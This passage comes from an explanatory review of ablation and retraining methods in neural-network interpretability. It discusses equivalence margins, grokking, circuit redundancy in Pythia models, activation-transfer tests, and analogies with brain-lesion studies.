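| Replace the corrector with a timed, scripted retreat (one task) | +1.9 | Extends beyond the margin | No difference detected |
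| Leave the corrector in control for 80 steps instead of 40 | −4.2 | −6.4 to −2.0 | Worse |

The timer passes the equivalence test, but its interval excludes zero, so Sheng and colleagues describe the effect as "no more than a few points, in a consistent direction". The scripted retreat's interval contains zero but is too wide to establish equivalence.

These intervals reflect variation between test scenes, not between training runs. When the researchers trained the same corrector with three seeds, its benefit on one task ranged from 13.4 to 17.4 points, a spread almost as large as the margin. The equivalence results therefore apply to the particular correctors they trained, and another run with the same data might give a different result.

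### What to report

A report of a retraining ablation should contain:

- the number of independent runs in each arm, including failed and abandoned ones;
- what varied between runs (starting weights, data order or both), and how much repeated runs of one seed differed;
- the score of every run, and an interval for the difference that treats runs as the unit;
- the training length and schedule, and how many runs were still on a plateau at the end;
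- how each arm's output became a score, including the readout, the checkpoint rule and the test items;
- the smallest effect of interest, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results;
- for a null result, the size of the effect in the positive control and how often the test detected it;
- a conclusion that distinguishes "equivalent within the margin" from "no difference detected", and "formed in none of 8 runs" from "cannot form".

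## What these tests cannot show about cause

With enough runs and matched controls, a researcher can be confident that removing a component changed the result. But that finding does not show what produced the behaviour in the original model, because different causal histories can give the same scores.

### Necessity holds for one training recipe

A retraining ablation compares runs of a single recipe: one dataset, architecture, optimiser and training budget. A component that is necessary in one recipe may be unnecessary in another. On the recall task, for instance, most runs without the orthogonalised read succeeded with a longer learning-rate schedule.

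Grokking, or delayed success on new examples, is a more extreme case. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mallinar and colleagues, who produced grokking on modular arithmetic without a neural network or gradient descent, so neither is necessary for grokking in general. But when Truong and colleagues trained an MLP and a one-layer transformer on the same arithmetic task, only the transformer grokked. The MLP's accuracy on new examples was still near zero after 80,000 steps.

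The training data matter too. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents to judge whether noisy dots were moving left or right. The agents had a recurrent layer and averaged 93.3% accuracy. Agents with the same architecture that trained only on noiseless dots averaged no more than 80.3%, the highest accuracy a hand-built model could achieve from one sample of motion. Both groups had the recurrent layer, but only the agents trained on noisy dots benefited from using it during training.

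The training recipe also determines which routes to a behaviour are available. Suppose a network can learn a task by route A or route B. Route A normally forms at step 1,000 and lowers the loss so much that almost no gradient remains to build route B, which would otherwise have formed at step 1,500.

| Route blocked during training | Behaviour present at step 1,200? | Behaviour present at step 2,000? |
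|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, by A | Yes, by A |
| A | No | Yes, by B |
| B | Yes, by A | Yes, by A |
| Both | No | No |

With a budget of 1,200 steps, route A is needed in training. With 2,000 steps, either route is enough, so neither is needed on its own. Under both budgets, A produced the behaviour in the ordinary run and B never formed, so the 2,000-step result does not mean that A played no part.

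Removing A from the finished model would reveal the mistake, because there is no B to take over. But if both routes had formed and each was enough alone, removing A would also have little effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows Mueller in calling this problem overdetermination.

When a model fails to learn a behaviour without a component, it is best to claim only that the component is necessary under the training recipe used, and to retrain with a generous budget. Wolff and colleagues continued training some of the rats with the silenced motor cortex pathway for more than 60,000 trials, twice the original limit, and these rats still failed to learn the skill. Repeated failures can't prove that a component is necessary under every recipe, because an untried recipe might succeed without it, and one success would be enough to disprove necessity.

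### The same behaviour from a different computation

A retrained model can match the original's scores by computing the answer in another way. Wispinski and colleagues tested this by replacing the recurrent layer with a non-recurrent one with the same number of units. Recurrence was unnecessary by these measures, because the new agents learned faster than the recurrent ones, their accuracy exceeded 80.3%, and their choices and response times varied with task difficulty in a similar way.

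The internal activity differed. In the recurrent agents, evidence for left or right built up gradually before a response, as it does in some neurons of monkeys that perform this task. In the agents without recurrence, it appeared only in the time step before the response. Wispinski and colleagues conclude that these agents used *extrema detection*, waiting for one sample strong enough to trigger an answer.

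Two agents can behave similarly even though they decide in different ways. Suppose both see a series of numbers, and positive numbers are evidence for "right". One agent answers when the running total reaches 5, while the other answers when a single number reaches 5.

| Samples | Agent that adds | Agent that waits for an extreme |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, +5 | Answers at the fourth sample | Answers at the fourth sample |
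| +2, +2, +2, +2 | Answers at the third sample | Never answers |

The example also explains how agents without recurrence could exceed the accuracy limit for one sample. They based each answer on one sample, but they could wait for a clear one. High accuracy alone is therefore a weak sign that the recurrent agents were accumulating evidence, and the argument depends mostly on the recordings of internal activity.

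The recurrent agents also had more weights, as Wispinski and colleagues acknowledge, but the extra weights probably don't explain the change in mechanism. An agent without recurrence receives only the last four frames, the task signals, and its own last action and reward. Until it answers, its last action is always "wait", so the agent cannot keep a running total, however many weights it has.

Researchers can measure the computation as well as the score, or test inputs on which the candidate computations give different answers, such as the steady weak evidence in the second row. The label swaps that separated in-context learning from CIWL worked the same way.

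Animals can also recover a behaviour without fully restoring the activity that produced it. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The song was severely disturbed for about two months and then recovered, although the circuit's activity had only partly returned to normal.

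### Side effects of interfering with training

An intervention during training can affect the behaviour by some path other than the intended one. Truong and colleagues tried to rule out one such path in their study of grokking. They measured how widely the activations just before the output layer spread over the d available directions. If pₖ is the share of the variance along the kth principal direction, the *normalised spectral entropy* is

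H = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log d

H is 1 when the variance is equal in every direction and 0 when all of it lies in one direction. In ten ordinary runs, H began to fall sharply about 1,020 steps before the network handled new cases. To test whether this fall causes grokking, the researchers tried to prevent the fall by replacing each example's activation z with 0.9z + 0.1z′ at every training step, where z′ came from another example in the batch.

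Mixing might have changed the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, which is a rival explanation for grokking. Another set of runs therefore kept the mixing but rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs.

| Training | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixed activations | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixed activations, norm matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

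The delay grew when the norm was the same, so a difference in norm can't explain it. The mean of 22,664 leaves out two runs that had not grokked by step 50,000, so the true delay is longer.

Truong and colleagues note that mixing may also change how gradients flow, how the optimiser scales its steps, and how attention behaves. They did not control for these side effects, so they call their evidence "interventional" rather than fully causal.

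A short calculation suggests a further problem. If z and z′ come from unrelated examples and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance after mixing is about

0.9²Σ + 0.1²Σ = 0.82Σ

Mixing shrinks every variance by the same factor, so it doesn't directly change the shares pₖ or the entropy. The entropy stays high because the network learns differently, so slow learning could cause both the high entropy and the late grokking. A fall in entropy is also not enough for grokking, since in the MLP it dropped from 0.76 to 0.15 with no improvement on new cases.

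Neuroscientists use sham treatments to control for side effects. Wolff and colleagues needed two viruses to silence the motor cortex pathway, one carrying the gene for a toxin and the other activating it. Rats that received only the toxin virus learned normally, so the injection and the inactive gene did not cause the failure to learn. A similar grokking experiment would keep the entropy high directly, perhaps with an extra term in the loss, and compare this with an equally large disturbance that lets the entropy fall.

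### Different circuits can perform the same computation

Researchers often treat the circuit they find for a task as the mechanism the model uses for that task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption with a copying task. The input is five tokens, a target, ten other tokens and then the first five again, and the model has to output the target. The researchers kept this rule fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the model's training text.

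One study used ACDC, an automatic circuit search, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each model had four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three repeats of each, which gave 75 circuits. Removing any one circuit lowered accuracy to 0.44% or less, and usually to zero. All 75 therefore passed a necessity test, although they contained different connections.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that only one band's circuit contained. If these extra connections did something specific to that band, they should have helped it much more than the others.

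| Measure | 70 million weights | 1.4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Connections found in all three repeats for the same band | 68–73% | 21–27% |
| Gain in accuracy on the band they came from | 0.122 | 0.756 |
| Gain in accuracy on the other conditions | 0.099 | 0.733 |

In the larger model, the other conditions got 97% of the benefit. Circuits from repeats of the same band also worked equally well on each other's test data, though most of their connections differed. The advantage for a connection's own band was small, at most 0.029 across the five models. It disappeared under zero ablation, but accuracy was then often too low for much difference to appear.

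To check whether this procedure would have found a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, depending on the first token. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is a good positive control, but these networks had only four layers, so it doesn't establish how sensitive the procedure is in Pythia.

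Circuits can still be useful when they are not unique. In the four larger Pythia models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared core lacked. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur is therefore a practical remedy. It remains unclear whether the model uses several routes at once or ACDC chooses arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. Removing several of the alternative circuits together would help settle this.

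The scoring method can also make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the fully shared core scored 0.85 higher when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of its components instead of only the selected ones.

### Necessity, decodability, repair and transfer

A necessity test alone cannot show what a component does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine. One example is a set of attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B that affects how well the model adds and subtracts clock times.

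| Evidence | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove five selected heads | The log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of task |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the activations of heads selected in this way | It identifies the kind of task with 77% to 91% accuracy |
| Same-prompt repair | Remove the leading head, then restore its normal activations at the prompt's tokens | This repairs 82% of the damage |
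| Transfer to another prompt | Copy the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rises by 1.209 |

In the last result, the head seems to have moved general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. Copying its activations made the answer about 3.4 times as likely, but the rise was even larger, at 1.338 or about 3.8 times, in a control where the copied activations came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. The head is also in the model's first layer and works directly on the token embeddings, so it was unlikely to hold a finished decision to add.

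None of the heads that Quirke tested for transfer passed cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The test may also have missed real effects. In one positive control, a known task signal raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Another control, a small trained transformer, contained a strong movable signal in only one of three seeds.

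One can also reasonably object to requiring transfer, because a head can do necessary work that depends on the rest of its prompt. Similarly, a transplanted component can fail because its new host uses a different encoding. A failed transfer is evidence against the claim that the head carries a reusable instruction, but not against the weaker claim that it takes part in the calculation, which the necessity and repair tests already support.

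### The comparison with brain lesions

Damage to a brain region can impair a function even if the region isn't specific to that function. To test for specificity, neuropsychologists standardly look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to region A impairs function X but not Y, and damage to region B impairs Y but not X. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating claims about neural networks, recommends extending this to a table of every circuit against every task. If the circuits are specific, ablating each one should have a large effect only on its own task.

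The check on the two-rule transformers was a double dissociation. Removing the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying and spared the memorised pairs, while removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. If one rule had just been harder, both ablations should have impaired it more than the other rule. However, *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* notes that Young and colleagues have questioned whether inferences from single and double dissociations in brains are reliable.

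Lesioned brains can reorganise over time, whereas a finished network's weights stay fixed, so it can't respond to an ablation except through self-repair within one forward pass. *The Neuroscience Lens* notes that networks can't adapt, but wrongly says that lesioned brains can't either. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes cases in which briefly silencing a region causes severe deficits, while animals with permanent lesions are unaffected or recover within days. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions* compared real lesions with the simulated removal of nodes from brain networks and found several differences, which it attributes to long-term reorganisation.

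| Experiment on a brain | Closest test on a network | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly silence a region in a trained animal | Remove a component from the finished model | Almost none |
| Make a permanent lesion and test weeks later | Remove a component, then continue training | Weeks, or many training steps |
| Make a lesion before the animal learns | Retrain without the component | All of learning |

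Ablating part of a finished model is therefore closer to briefly silencing a brain area than to lesioning it, and has the same weakness, which is that the deficit may come from an indirect effect on other parts. In one songbird study, silencing an area impaired song because it disrupted a downstream area, and the song recovered once the downstream area had adjusted its activity. The equivalent in a network is spoofing, where ablating a component sends misleading input to later components.

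Recovery can mislead in the opposite direction. According to *Methods matter*, an animal that permanently loses either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus has only temporary trouble making rapid eye movements, but one that loses both has lasting trouble. Each region connects separately to the circuits that move the eyes, so this is a biological example of two routes to the same behaviour.

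Under the philosopher Carl Craver's *mutual manipulability* account, a part belongs to a mechanism only if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. *The Neuroscience Lens* points out that researchers rarely test the second condition in neural networks, and suggests fine-tuning a model to lose an ability and then checking whether the relevant heads have changed. Finding a change would be useful, but finding none would be hard to interpret, because fine-tuning might suppress the answer in a later layer and leave the heads intact.

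Passing in both directions would not make a component specific to one task. The guide illustrates Craver's idea with a power line that a factory needs but that is not part of any manufacturing process. Stopping production would also reduce the current in the line, so the line passes both tests. It is excluded because it lies outside the factory. A shared component in a network's first layer is inside the network, so it can't be excluded this way, and only a comparison between tasks can show that it is general-purpose.

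Baumgartner and Gebharter raise a deeper objection in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. They argue that combining Craver's account with the theory of causation it was designed for implies either that no part ever counts as belonging to a mechanism or that belonging to a mechanism is a kind of causation. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) defends the account and replies that such critics have missed a distinction. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it affects two things by separate paths, as mixing activations may have done in the grokking study.

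Removing an attention head from the finished model tests what the behaviour consists of. Testing what caused the behaviour to form requires retraining the model.

### From small models to large ones

Many of the cleanest experiments use tiny networks and artificial tasks, but some evidence suggests that their lessons carry over. Méloux and colleagues listed every valid circuit in very small networks and found many for the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found interchangeable circuits in Pythia models of all five sizes. The induction circuit also carried over. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern belonged to the core that every condition shared.

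The measured amounts carried over much less well between model sizes. That core alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Studying only the smallest model would therefore have led to a large overestimate of how much accuracy a single shared core can keep in the largest. The number of weights is also an incomplete measure of scale. The 1-billion-weight Pythia has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million-weight one, and about an eighth as many connections for ACDC to search.

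Changing the task can affect the results as much as changing the model's size. On the copying task, circuits for rare tokens worked better on common tokens than circuits for common tokens did on rare ones, in all five models. On subject–verb agreement, this pattern reversed in four of the five. The grokking experiments used only one-layer transformers on a few kinds of algebra problem, so their entropy threshold may not apply to language models.

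Small models are most useful as counterexamples. One small network that needs a component during training but not in use refutes the general rule that a removable component never mattered. It can't show how often this happens in large language models, where several mechanisms may contribute to one answer and training rewards many abilities at once. Measuring that frequency requires repeating the test at several model sizes. Researchers have already run retraining tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, so this is feasible well beyond toy models.
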